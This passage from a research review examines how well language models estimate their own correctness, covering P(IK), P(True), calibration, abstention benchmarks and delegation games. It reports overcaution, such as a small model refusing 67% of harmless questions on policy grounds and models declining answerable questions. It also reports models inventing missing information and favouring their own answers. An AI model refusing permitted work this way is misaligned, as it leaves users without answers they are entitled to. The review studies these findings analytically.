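Kadavath and colleagues tested this with the two 12-billion-parameter models described earlier, A and B, which differed in their training data. On trivia questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B got right, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model was more confident on the questions that it alone got right, but only by about 0.06.

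That gap is hard to interpret. If each model was graded on a single answer per question, many of these questions could have had an intermediate p for both models, with only one succeeding by chance. For a question with p = 0.5 for both, the ideal gap is zero. The averages, all between 0.4 and 0.5, would fit that explanation, but they could also come from a mixture of very high and very low estimates.

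In a second test, each model was trained to predict the other's accuracy. Model B predicted its own results better than Model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. Both models predicted A's results equally well, at 0.863. The test therefore gave some evidence of self-knowledge in B but none in A.

More recent work also finds that models have little advantage in predicting their own accuracy. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict Kimi K2.6's accuracy without seeing Kimi's answers. By Brier score, its predictions were at least as good as those of Kimi trained to predict itself. The smallest Qwen model did much worse, so the predictor needs to be fairly capable. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked models whether they would answer questions correctly, and compared each tested model's judgments, averaged over 20 tries, with the average judgment of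 20 models. The group average predicted the tested model's success better on five of six benchmarks and about equally well on the sixth. However, averaging across models cancels out some of their individual errors, so a model could have some self-knowledge and still predict its own success less accurately than the group does.

How well a general sense of difficulty predicts correctness depends on the task. *HARISSA* (2026) trained a classifier to predict from the text of a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Its AUROC was 0.74 on difficult reasoning tasks but 0.53, barely better than guessing, on medical exam questions. Answering the medical questions depends on whether the model has learned a particular fact, and the wording gives little sign of that.

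*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run their layers repeatedly, and separates information about a question's difficulty from information about whether a particular answer is right. It uses hidden states from early in the reasoning, before the model has settled on an answer. Once the analysis accounted for each question's difficulty, these states added little when comparing different questions. They could still help to tell right from wrong answers to the same question, which no estimate of p can do.

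## Does judging a specific answer work better on intermediate questions?

Unlike P(IK), P(True) can have an error below the floor if the model gives right answers higher estimates than wrong answers to the same question. The possible gain is largest when p is near 0.5, where the floor is highest.

Because of this difference, *CALIBER* (2026) recommends training a model's pre-reasoning confidence on how often it solves the problem, and its post-reasoning confidence on whether the answer it gave is right.

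### The first experiments with P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) in 2022 on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most were plain language models that had not been further trained as chat assistants. At temperature 1, each model answered questions on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, school mathematics and programming. The researchers then measured its P(True) for one of its own answers.

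With a fixed prompt of six hand-written examples, P(True) was typically close to 50%, and on arithmetic it was nearly always above 50%. Right answers still tended to get higher values than wrong ones, so the largest model's ranking of answers was much better than its calibration. Adding 20 solved examples from the same test improved the calibration but improved the ranking only slightly.

Showing the model more of its own answers helped with both. In one example, a prompt about who was the third president of the United States lists five of its answers (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington) and then asks whether "James Monroe" is correct. These lists improved performance considerably on the three tasks with short answers, but less on school mathematics and programming. That may be because short answers can match exactly, while two correct programs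 can look different.

A list of five answers is a weak guide to which answer is right on intermediate questions. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and the model has only one wrong answer to choose from. If p is 0.6, the right answer appears at least three times in 68% of lists. If p is 0.4, this falls to 32%, so the wrong answer is usually the more common one. At p = 0.5, the list doesn't help unless the wrong answers differ from one another.

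Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge answers from models of other sizes. Answers from smaller models were easier to judge, whatever the size of the judge. This could be because, as they suggest, a model's own answers lie close to its "decision boundary for validity". Since a model writes answers it finds plausible, its mistakes tend to be the wrong answers it is least able to reject. Alternatively, they suggest, models may simply be overconfident about their own answers.

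The two explanations predict different errors. If a model is near a decision boundary, it gives right and wrong answers similar estimates, so P(True) does little better than P(IK) on intermediate questions. If it is overconfident, it gives both higher estimates, and the gap between them could stay large. The results with smaller models fit the boundary explanation, but smaller models also make cruder mistakes, which are easier for any judge to spot. These models also had no explicit information about which text they had written, so any overconfidence must have come from how plausible an answer seemed.

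### Right and wrong answers to the same question

The 2022 scores pool answers to many different questions, so a model could do well just by recognizing easy questions. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an extreme example with ten answers to each of two questions. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten score 1. One answer to the second question is right, and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5 within each question.

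A direct test compares right and wrong answers to the same question. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) ran this test on nine open models from 2024, using four sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. They sampled 30 answers per question and paired every right answer with every wrong one. P(True) was higher for the right answer in 62.3% of pairs, while confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 100 was higher in only 56.1%.

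This result mostly reflects intermediate questions. A question with 15 right answers out of 30 contributes 15 × 15 = 225 pairs, while a question with one right answer contributes 29. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute none.

A 62.3% to 37.7% advantage is real but small. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best use of this signal would cut the expected squared error at p = 0.5 only from 0.25 to about 0.24. The signal is more useful for choosing among many answers. When Taubenfeld and colleagues weighted votes by P(True), ten answers gave the same accuracy as about 19 equally weighted answers.

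Calibration was a poor guide to how well a method could tell right answers from wrong ones. Asking a model for a plain 0 or 1 gave the lowest expected calibration error of the four methods tested (0.005 after a correction), but the method favored the right answer in only 52.2% of pairs.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer open models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They used four formulas to measure how sharply each model favored its most likely next words. For every model and formula, this certainty was a better guide to which questions the model usually got right than to which answers to a single question were right. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it was nearly useless for comparing answers to the same question. Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was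 concentrated near the end. These models might do better with P(True), which judges the finished answer instead of measuring certainty during writing.

Evidence from perceptual tasks also suggests that models have some information beyond difficulty. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) used tasks where the experimenter controls the strength of the stimulus. Adding a model's confidence, read from its output scores, to a predictor based on stimulus strength raised the AUROC for predicting correct answers from 0.952 to 0.970 on a contrast task and from 0.908 to 0.922 on a shape task. Confidence also predicted correctness among trials of similar stimulus strength.

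The way models check answers may limit how well they judge them on intermediate questions. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that models tend to check a proposed solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing the two. On harder problems, they rejected more right answers because their own solutions were more often wrong. How often they rejected wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty.

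Suppose a model with p = 0.5 checks an answer this way and approves it only if its new answer matches. If the model has only one possible wrong answer, it will approve right and wrong answers equally often, 50% of the time. If it has five wrong answers, each with a 10% chance, it will still approve right answers 50% of the time but any particular wrong answer only 10% of the time. So at the same p, P(True) should work better when a model's mistakes are spread across many wrong answers than when it keeps making the same mistake.

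Checking a long solution step by step gives the model more information. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. On all but a few problems, the share of steps they judged accurately was higher than the share they had got right. Approving every step would have made these shares equal, so the models did better than blind approval. This is weaker evidence for solutions where most steps are wrong, because rejecting every step would also have produced a higher share of accurate judgments.

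### The plausibility of the wrong answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studied how well Google's open model Gemma 3 27B recognizes its own mistakes. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions at temperature 0, without reasoning first, and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed it each question with its answer and asked it to verify the answer with "Y" or "N".

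The model approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. About five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. Its sensitivity, d′, was 1.67. In signal detection theory, d′ is the distance between the average signals for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations of the noise. The model could therefore tell right from wrong fairly well, but its threshold for approval was low. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had a similar d′ of 1.63.

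If a model judged its answers by the same probabilities it used to write them at temperature 0, it would have little basis for finding mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues found that the probabilities of the answer's words did not predict which wrong answers the model would approve (AUROC 0.48), but its stated confidence did (0.74). So the model seems to evaluate a finished answer partly independently of how it wrote it.

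A d′ of 1.67 still doesn't measure how well the model separates answers to the same question. Each question had only one answer, so the model could have rejected some answers because the questions looked hard. A second experiment avoided this problem by showing the model several wrong answers to each of 1,929 questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a hard wrong answer (plausible and close to the right answer), an easy one (related to the topic but clearly wrong) and an unrelated one.

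| Wrong answer shown | Share approved | Mean stated confidence | Sensitivity (d′) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own | 59% | — | 1.78 |
| Hard | 31% | 0.31 | 2.57 |
| Easy | 11% | 0.12 | 3.07 |
| Unrelated | 2% | 0.06 | 5.08 |

The hard, easy and unrelated answers belong to the same questions, so differences in p can't explain why the model approved 31% of one kind and 2% of another. The error in P(True) depends on how plausible the answer is as well as how difficult the question is. Two questions with p = 0.5 can differ greatly in how easily the model spots its mistakes. A model that sometimes gives "Punta Gorda" and sometimes "Belmopan" as the capital of Toledo District will probably find its wrong answer harder to reject than one that occasionally writes something absurd.

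The model's own wrong answers seem the most plausible, as the boundary explanation predicts, but this comparison is less reliable because they come only from questions the model got wrong, while the other three rows include questions it got right. If it got about three-quarters of these questions right, as in the main experiment, the results would fit a model that approves 59% of plausible wrong answers on the questions it got wrong and 22% on the rest. In that case, its own mistakes would be no harder to reject than GPT-4o's plausible ones.

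Kumaran and colleagues also estimated p for each question from 20 answers at temperature 1. They trained one linear probe on the model's activations to predict p and another to predict whether the model would approve its answer. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.007). Perpendicular probes can still give correlated scores, so this alone doesn't show that the two signals are independent.

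A regression gives better evidence. It predicted whether the model would change its answer when asked again. Its inputs were p, stated confidence, the "Y" or "N" response and the probability of the answer's words. Adding the approval probe to these raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958, so the model has information about a particular answer that p doesn't capture. But the regression controlled for p and didn't compare error detection on hard, intermediate and easy questions.

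### Whose answer is it?

In the experiment with several wrong answers, the prompt called every answer "the candidate's answer", including the model's own. Gemma approved most of its own mistakes even without being told they were its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* instead kept the answer the same and changed who appeared to have given it.

The researchers took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and presented each of the four options in turn as the answer. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They asked for confidence as P(True), as a percentage or in words from "very low" to "very high". They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU and three other question sets, and GPT-5.2 on MMLU alone.

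The table shows how much higher confidence was, on average, when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

| Questions and models | P(True) | Percentage | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, six open models | 15.8 points | 18.1 points | 26.8 points |
| MMLU without options, six open models | 7.5 points | 16.5 points | 19.6 points |
| GSM8K, six open models | 19.5 points | 10.1 points | 13.5 points |
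| TruthfulQA, six open models | 9.4 points | 8.0 points | 10.9 points |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 points | 11.2 points | 22.2 points |

The effect varied a lot between models. For percentages on MMLU, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. The wording may have contributed to the effect, because one version of the percentage prompt used "your answer" and the other used "the answer".

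Changing the apparent author didn't remove overconfidence. Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average totals were between 198% and 315% for answers presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% for answers presented as the user's.

This bias affected both right and wrong answers, so it isn't specific to intermediate questions. It could even make the errors largest on hard questions instead. If a model gives 0.7 to every right answer and 0.3 to every wrong one, its expected squared error is 0.09 at every p. If ownership adds 0.158 to both numbers, the average increase in P(True) on MMLU, the error becomes 0.20 at p = 0.05, 0.11 at p = 0.5 and 0.03 at p = 0.95. The added confidence raises the error most on hard questions because nearly all the answers there are wrong.

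Presenting a model's answer as the user's is an easy way to reduce this bias. It lowered the expected calibration error of P(True) on MMLU by an average of 9.8 points. It can't help much with mistakes that look plausible regardless of who wrote them.

### Confidence before and after answering

If seeing the answer helps, a model's confidence should predict correctness better after it answers than before. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared confidence before and after answering in seven models on factual, mathematical and logical questions. Before attempting each question, the model estimated its chance of success as a percentage. It then answered and estimated the chance that its answer was correct.

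For the five open models, which have about 7 to 32 billion parameters, AUROC rose in all 15 combinations of model and subject, but only by 0.02 to 0.08. Qwen3-32B's AUROC, for example, rose from 0.67 to 0.71 on factual questions and from 0.59 to 0.63 on logic.

A second paper by Kale, *Beyond Calibration* (2026), gives detailed results for the other two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. (It is unrelated to the 2022 paper on classifiers with the same main title.) Kale used 750 TriviaQA questions, 500 user-written mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

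| Model | Questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
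| | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Seeing the answer made little difference on trivia. The largest gain was on mathematics, where Claude's confidence went from useless to fairly good at separating right answers from wrong ones. A written solution gives a model steps to check, while a trivia answer is often just a name. GPT-5.4's calibration on logic improved a lot but its AUROC hardly changed, so it probably lowered its confidence on right and wrong answers alike without getting much better at recognizing its mistakes.

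Claude appears to have become more overconfident after solving logic puzzles, but this result is doubtful. Kale's earlier paper gives Claude's calibration error after answering as 0.27 instead of 0.472, and GPT-5.4's before answering as 0.38 instead of 0.483. The other figures for these two models match after rounding, even though the papers describe different sets of questions. Both papers do report that Claude's AUROC on logic fell from about 0.77 to 0.70.

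These comparisons can't show whether the gains were largest on intermediate questions, because both papers used temperature 0, which leaves essentially no intermediate questions. The second paper also limited answers to 450 tokens (roughly 300 to 350 English words), which may have cut off some longer solutions.

A model can also become more certain without becoming more accurate. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B increasingly long portions of its own solutions to mathematics problems and repeatedly asked whether it could solve the problem correctly. The probability of "Yes" moved toward 0 or 1 as the model saw more of its solution. But the reported AUROC measures how well the early probabilities predicted the model's final "Yes" or "No", so it could rise even if that verdict was wrong.

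Models' confidence in some wrong answers falls only slightly after they answer. For *Beyond Calibration*, two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude by type of error. Average confidence was highest for answers with invented facts or misused theorems (0.84 before answering and 0.76 afterward) and lowest for answers with faulty reasoning but no invented facts.

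## What do knowledge-boundary benchmarks and abstention tests show?

A model that can abstain has to turn its estimate of its own knowledge into a decision about whether to answer. If the middle-band hypothesis is right, most errors in these decisions should occur on questions of intermediate difficulty. A test can show this only if it includes such questions and identifies which ones are intermediate for the model being tested. Most knowledge-boundary benchmarks, which measure whether models can tell what they know from what they don't, draw that boundary without identifying these questions.

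### Questions that have no answer

Many benchmarks mix ordinary questions with unanswerable ones and count how often a model declines each kind. SelfAware, from 2023, is an early example. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) scores methods on it by averaging accuracy on the answerable questions with the share of unanswerable questions that the method flags as unknown. Wang and Lu's preferred signal is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible words. Entropy scored 76.7% on the answerable questions and 56.5% on the unanswerable ones.

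*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or ask for an opinion. Others leave out essential information, such as a question about how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. The researchers created unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting everything before the final question.

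Researchers tested 20 models from the generation of GPT-4o and o1. The share of unanswerable questions that models declined to answer ranged from nearly all on one dataset to almost none on another, and larger Llama models did hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. These two reasoning models often invented the information missing from the questions.

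These results provide little evidence about intermediate questions. If a question has no right answer, p is 0 for every model, so the unanswerable half of such a benchmark contains only one level of difficulty. The answerable half can contain every level, but the labels don't distinguish a fact that a model always recalls from one it never recalls. A model could decline every unanswerable question and still misjudge every question with p near 0.5. It could also lose credit for good judgment, because the benchmark penalizes declining any answerable question, including those the model would get wrong.

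### Know2Guess

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 1,200 questions into four zones. Zone A has 420 questions about relatively prominent facts, such as where Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor. Zone B has 300 about less prominent facts. Zone C has 240 questions from the same kinds of sources, but they include a complication, such as a plausible wrong answer in the question itself. Zone D has 240 questions with no supported answer. One asks who received the "Valewick Medal" for a radio series, but neither the medal nor the series seems to exist.

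The researchers gave nine open models 1,080 of these questions and collected one answer to each at temperature 0. The prompt let the models answer, say they didn't know, or refuse on policy grounds. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
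| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 94% | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 41% | 58% | under 1% |

Qwen3-8B declined all of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined more than a third of the answerable ones. Meng and colleagues count all of the latter refusals as unnecessary. Many were probably justified, since the model was right on only 54% of the answerable questions it attempted. If it would have done no better on the 312 it declined, at least 145 of those refusals avoided a wrong answer.

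Qwen3.5-9B had the best overall score. It declined 92% of the questions that had no answer, but at most 11% of the answerable questions it couldn't answer correctly (it got 399 wrong and declined 49). For Mistral, the corresponding limit is 6%. Strict matching against a list of accepted answers may have marked some right answers wrong, but hardly enough to account for such a large gap. Whether a model declines questions about something nonexistent, such as a made-up medal, is apparently a poor predictor of whether it declines questions about real facts it doesn't know.

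One reason may be that the invented questions are worded differently. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the frequencies of words and short strings of letters in the 120 development questions. On the test questions, it separated Zone D from the other zones with an AUROC of 0.98. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" predicted an unanswerable question, while "is" and "what" predicted an answerable one. The classifier uses no factual knowledge, so a model could do well on Zone D just by recognizing the style.

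The zones don't measure difficulty for a particular model either. Llama got 40% of Zone C right but 29% of Zone B, while Qwen3-8B got 18% of Zone C and 31% of Zone B. An accuracy of 40% in a zone could also mean that the model always gets 40% of the questions right and always misses the rest, or that it has a 40% chance of getting each question right. With one answer per question, there is no way to tell which.

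### Letting the model draw the boundary

Other benchmarks test how well a model judges its own ability. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models very hard questions, mostly in science, and then asked each model whether it knew how to solve the problem. A "yes" counts as correct if the model's answer was right, and a "no" if it was wrong. The score is the share of correct judgments.

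This test could reveal failures on intermediate questions because its labels depend on the model, but its score can't show them because it combines all levels of difficulty. A model that gets 10% of the questions right scores 90% by always saying "no", and one that gets 60% right scores 60% by always saying "yes", even though neither has distinguished its successes from its failures. Even a model that knows exactly how likely it is to answer correctly has an expected score of only 50% on questions where that probability is 0.5, unless it can also judge the particular answer it gave. AwarenessBench runs models without a reasoning mode at temperature 0, which leaves essentially no intermediate questions for them.

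Li and colleagues also compared models with high-school students, PhD students and engineers. The lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 51% on self-awareness, which includes this task. But the researchers set the human score at 100% on another self-awareness task, recognizing one's own writing, so the gap doesn't measure how well people know the limits of their knowledge.

In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write 450 tasks it considered feasible for itself and 450 it considered infeasible, with instructions to get close to its limits. They then gave the model 400 of each and recorded whether it attempted the task or declared it infeasible, and why. At best, this second verdict matched the model's original one 80% of the time.

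The disagreements went in both directions. When a task tested the limits of a model's abilities, models tended to write it as feasible and later call it infeasible. When a task lacked context, they more often did the reverse. Tasks written close to a model's own limits might include many intermediate ones, but the study measures only consistency, since nobody checked whether the models could do the tasks. Some disagreements are also unrelated to knowledge, because the infeasible tasks include unethical requests, and a task counts as a disagreement even if the model calls it infeasible both times, as long as the reasons differ.

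Wang and Lu automate the search for a model's knowledge boundary. A second model generates a series of questions for the tested model and earns a reward whenever the entropy of the replies changes sharply. A question counts as inside the boundary if the entropy is low and outside it if the entropy is high. Because the method detects uncertainty, it counts a question as known even when the model confidently gets it wrong.

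### A threshold on confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, come closer to a direct test because they measured both abstention and accuracy on each question. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o first had to choose one. They measured its confidence as the probability it gave to that choice, after a correction fitted on other questions.

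The researchers then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no right answer among the options, although every question had one, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions.

To measure difficulty, they ran GPT-4o on each question 20 times at temperature 0.8, shuffling the options every time, and took the share of right answers. This is close to p as defined here, except that it also averages over the order of the options. They then fitted a logistic model:

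chance of abstaining = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty score),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time. Kumaran and colleagues put it at about 77% for GPT-4o. The estimate depends on what else is in the model: with confidence as the only predictor, b₀ is 2.746 and b₁ is −4.871, which puts the threshold at 2.746/4.871, or 56%.

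The transition is gradual, so GPT-4o sometimes abstains when its confidence is well above the threshold and sometimes answers when its confidence is well below it. The table shows where this would produce errors, assuming that confidence equals p and that the model should answer whenever p is above 0.5. It uses the slope of −4.871 with both estimates of the threshold.

| p | Correct decision | Wrong decisions, threshold 56% | Wrong decisions, threshold 77% |
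| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | abstain | 10% | 4% |
| 0.3 | abstain | 22% | 9% |
| 0.7 | answer | 34% | 58% |
| 0.9 | answer | 16% | 35% |

The errors are most common when the model's probability of answering correctly, p, is between 0.5 and the threshold for answering. In this range, the model declines questions it would probably get right. A higher threshold produces more of these errors and fewer wrong attempts at hard questions. With a threshold of 0.77, the model makes more errors at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.3, so "intermediate" only roughly describes where they occur.

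The correct boundary also depends on the penalty for an error. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and abstaining scores zero, the model should answer only when its probability of being right, p, is above 0.75, so it should decline a question with p = 0.7. GPT-4o had instructions to be safe, so a high threshold may have been a reasonable response to the prompt.

In practice, though, confidence differed from p. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the difficulty score did, and once the regression included confidence, difficulty added almost no predictive power. A rough calculation from the reported fit suggests that GPT-4o abstained on about 72% of the questions it never got right and about 48% of those it always got right, so many of its errors were on easy questions. But a logistic curve can only rise or fall steadily, so this fit could miss an extra cluster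 of errors at intermediate difficulty.

The overall results also suggest that abstention was only loosely related to accuracy. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer all of them, and on 69.1% of those it chose to answer. Unless many of its answers changed between the two runs, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

An experiment with Gemma 3 27B supports the same reading. Kumaran and colleagues shifted the model's internal activations in a direction associated with high or low confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence, which is good evidence that the confidence signal helps cause the decision to abstain. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Gemma answered about half of the additional questions correctly,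 well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Telling a model which confidence threshold to use works only partly. When the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a stated percentage, it abstained more often as the percentage rose. But on questions where its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even when the threshold was only 46%. Across the four models in the main analysis, abstention rates without a stated threshold ranged from 27% to 82%. The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of that analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.

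### How much depends on the prompt

How often a model abstains depends on how the prompt is worded as well as on what the model knows. In Meng and colleagues' tests, a shorter prompt raised the share of unanswerable questions that Llama 3 8B declined from 11% to 73%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 41% to 37%. Kumaran and colleagues found that the prompt they had used to give GPT-4o a threshold for answering barely worked on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. They tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain on every question when the threshold was 100%.

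Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false, and changed only the list of allowed answers. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time, although every problem had a true or false answer. Accuracy fell most for GPT-5.4-nano on one of the two sets of problems, from 62% to 23%. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, adding "Unknown" had little effect.

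When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the meaningless word almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". In one reply, a model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

The researchers then removed the extra option and asked again about the problems the models had declined. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these problems, but that is true of only some of them. A model would also get 66% right if it could solve 32% of the problems and guessed on the rest, or if it had p = 0.66 on every problem. In the second case, all of the declined problems would be intermediate. One answer per problem can't distinguish these possibilities.

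Difficulty had some effect on abstention. The models chose "Unknown" more often on problems that needed more steps, but they sometimes chose it on over 20% of problems that needed only one to three. The choice was also fairly stable, with the models declining 66% of the same problems in all three repeat runs.

In a logic problem, "Unknown" may also mean that the premises don't determine whether the conclusion is true or false, so a model that chooses it could be making a logical mistake rather than admitting ignorance. That would explain why the option had so little effect on multiple-choice questions. It also fits the explanations the models gave, since in at least 94.6% of cases they attributed the choice to the problem being unanswerable. Tests that count every "Unknown" as a self-estimate would then also measure mistakes in logic.

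A refusal can be even less informative. With the standard prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 67% of the Know2Guess questions on policy grounds, including harmless ones. Meng and colleagues gave no credit for these refusals, but a benchmark that counted every refusal as "I don't know" would have made the model look cautious.

### Answering or delegating

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) describes the Delegate Game, which gives a model a reason to decline questions. The model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and its goal is to maximize the number the team gets right. The prompt includes earlier questions with feedback on the teammate's answers, so the model can judge how good the teammate is.

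The model should answer when its probability of being right, p, is above the teammate's, q, and delegate when p is below q, so the boundary depends on the teammate's ability. If the teammate is right 70% of the time, the model should delegate a question with p = 0.6.

A wrong choice lowers the team's expected score by the difference between p and q. When q is 0.7, wrongly delegating a question with p = 0.75 lowers it by 0.05 points, while wrongly answering one with p = 0.1 lowers it by 0.6. Even if models make most of their wrong choices near the boundary, the few far from it can lower the score more.

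Ackerman tested models from early 2024 to August 2025 on factual and scientific questions, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. Each model first answered questions alone, then chose whether to answer or defer to a teammate. After controlling for features such as topic and question length, the correlation between past success and the decision to answer was never above 0.3. Many models had some ability to choose when to answer, and newer ones tended to be better at it. But only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's accuracy above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

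Success on one earlier attempt is a noisy measure of whether a model can answer a question, so a correlation of 0.3 is better than it looks. The models changed nearly 30% of their answers between the earlier test and the game, even on questions they chose to answer. If a model's chance of answering correctly were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and it answered exactly when that chance was above 0.5, its choices would have a correlation of only 0.5 with the results of a single earlier attempt. The models fell well short of that, and they often relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

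*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the game, separates two kinds of error. A model wrongly answers when it keeps a question it previously got wrong, and wrongly delegates when it hands its teammate a question it previously got right. After adjustment for the teammate's ability, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned toward wrongly answering, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned toward wrongly delegating. The same pattern appeared when models had no teammate and could pass instead, so misjudging the teammate's ability doesn't explain it.

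Question type also mattered. Models tended to answer too many reasoning questions, especially in short-answer form. The threshold for answering seems to vary by model and task, rather than models being overconfident everywhere. Neither report groups errors by p, so they can't show whether either kind of error is more common at intermediate p.

Recent models that reason before answering are also only slightly more likely to delegate the questions they fail on their own. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, gave nine open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families two sets of questions that require combining several facts, and let them answer or call a search tool. In 17 of 18 combinations of model and question set, the models called the tool more often on questions they had failed without it, but the median difference was only 5.6 percentage points. Whether a model had failed a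 question was again judged from one attempt at temperature 0.

When the researchers instead offered a free expert, described in the prompt as returning a correct answer, models still answered between 19% and 96% of the questions themselves. With a perfect expert, a model should defer whenever its probability p of being correct is below 1, so keeping any intermediate question is a mistake. Some models kept most of their questions, even though none of the nine open models was right more than 83% of the time on its own.

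Saxena and Upadhyay also ended the models' reasoning with either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The doubtful sentence raised the rate of tool calls by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with the confident one, and by 53 to 70 points in two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. Among the decisions that changed in the nine open models, a median of 42% matched what the model could do unaided, only about two points better than if the questions had been chosen at random.

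## Does leaving intermediate questions out of training improve self-evaluation?

Changing the prompt has an erratic effect on how often models decline questions, so researchers also train them to decline. In abstention fine-tuning, they ask a model many questions, then train it to answer the ones it got right and say "I don't know" to the ones it got wrong. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used early Llama models and sorted the questions by one answer each. Its main version always trained the model on the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Another version replaced the answer with an expression of uncertainty for questions the model had got wrong. An and colleagues use the name R-Tuning for a version of this second kind, with "I don't know" as the replacement.

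The labels are least reliable for intermediate questions. If the training set includes 1,000 questions with p = 0.5, sorting them by whether one sampled answer is correct puts about 500 in each group, and a second round of answers would move about half of the questions to the other group. Two labels for the same question disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 and 18% at p = 0.9. At temperature 0 the labels are repeatable, but they still don't show how close a question is to the boundary between known and unknown. A question counts as known if the model gives the right word a probability of 0.51 and a single rival 0.49, but as unknown if those numbers are swapped.

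Noisy labels aren't necessarily harmful, because a model can average over them. Kadavath and colleagues' models did this when they learned P(IK) from 30 labels per question. But with only one label per question, a model may memorize the labels, so experiments are needed to determine whether leaving out intermediate questions helps.

### Training on the clearest questions

An and colleagues' method, GeoDe, leaves out questions that look ambiguous in the model's internal activations. For Qwen3-8B, it works as follows:

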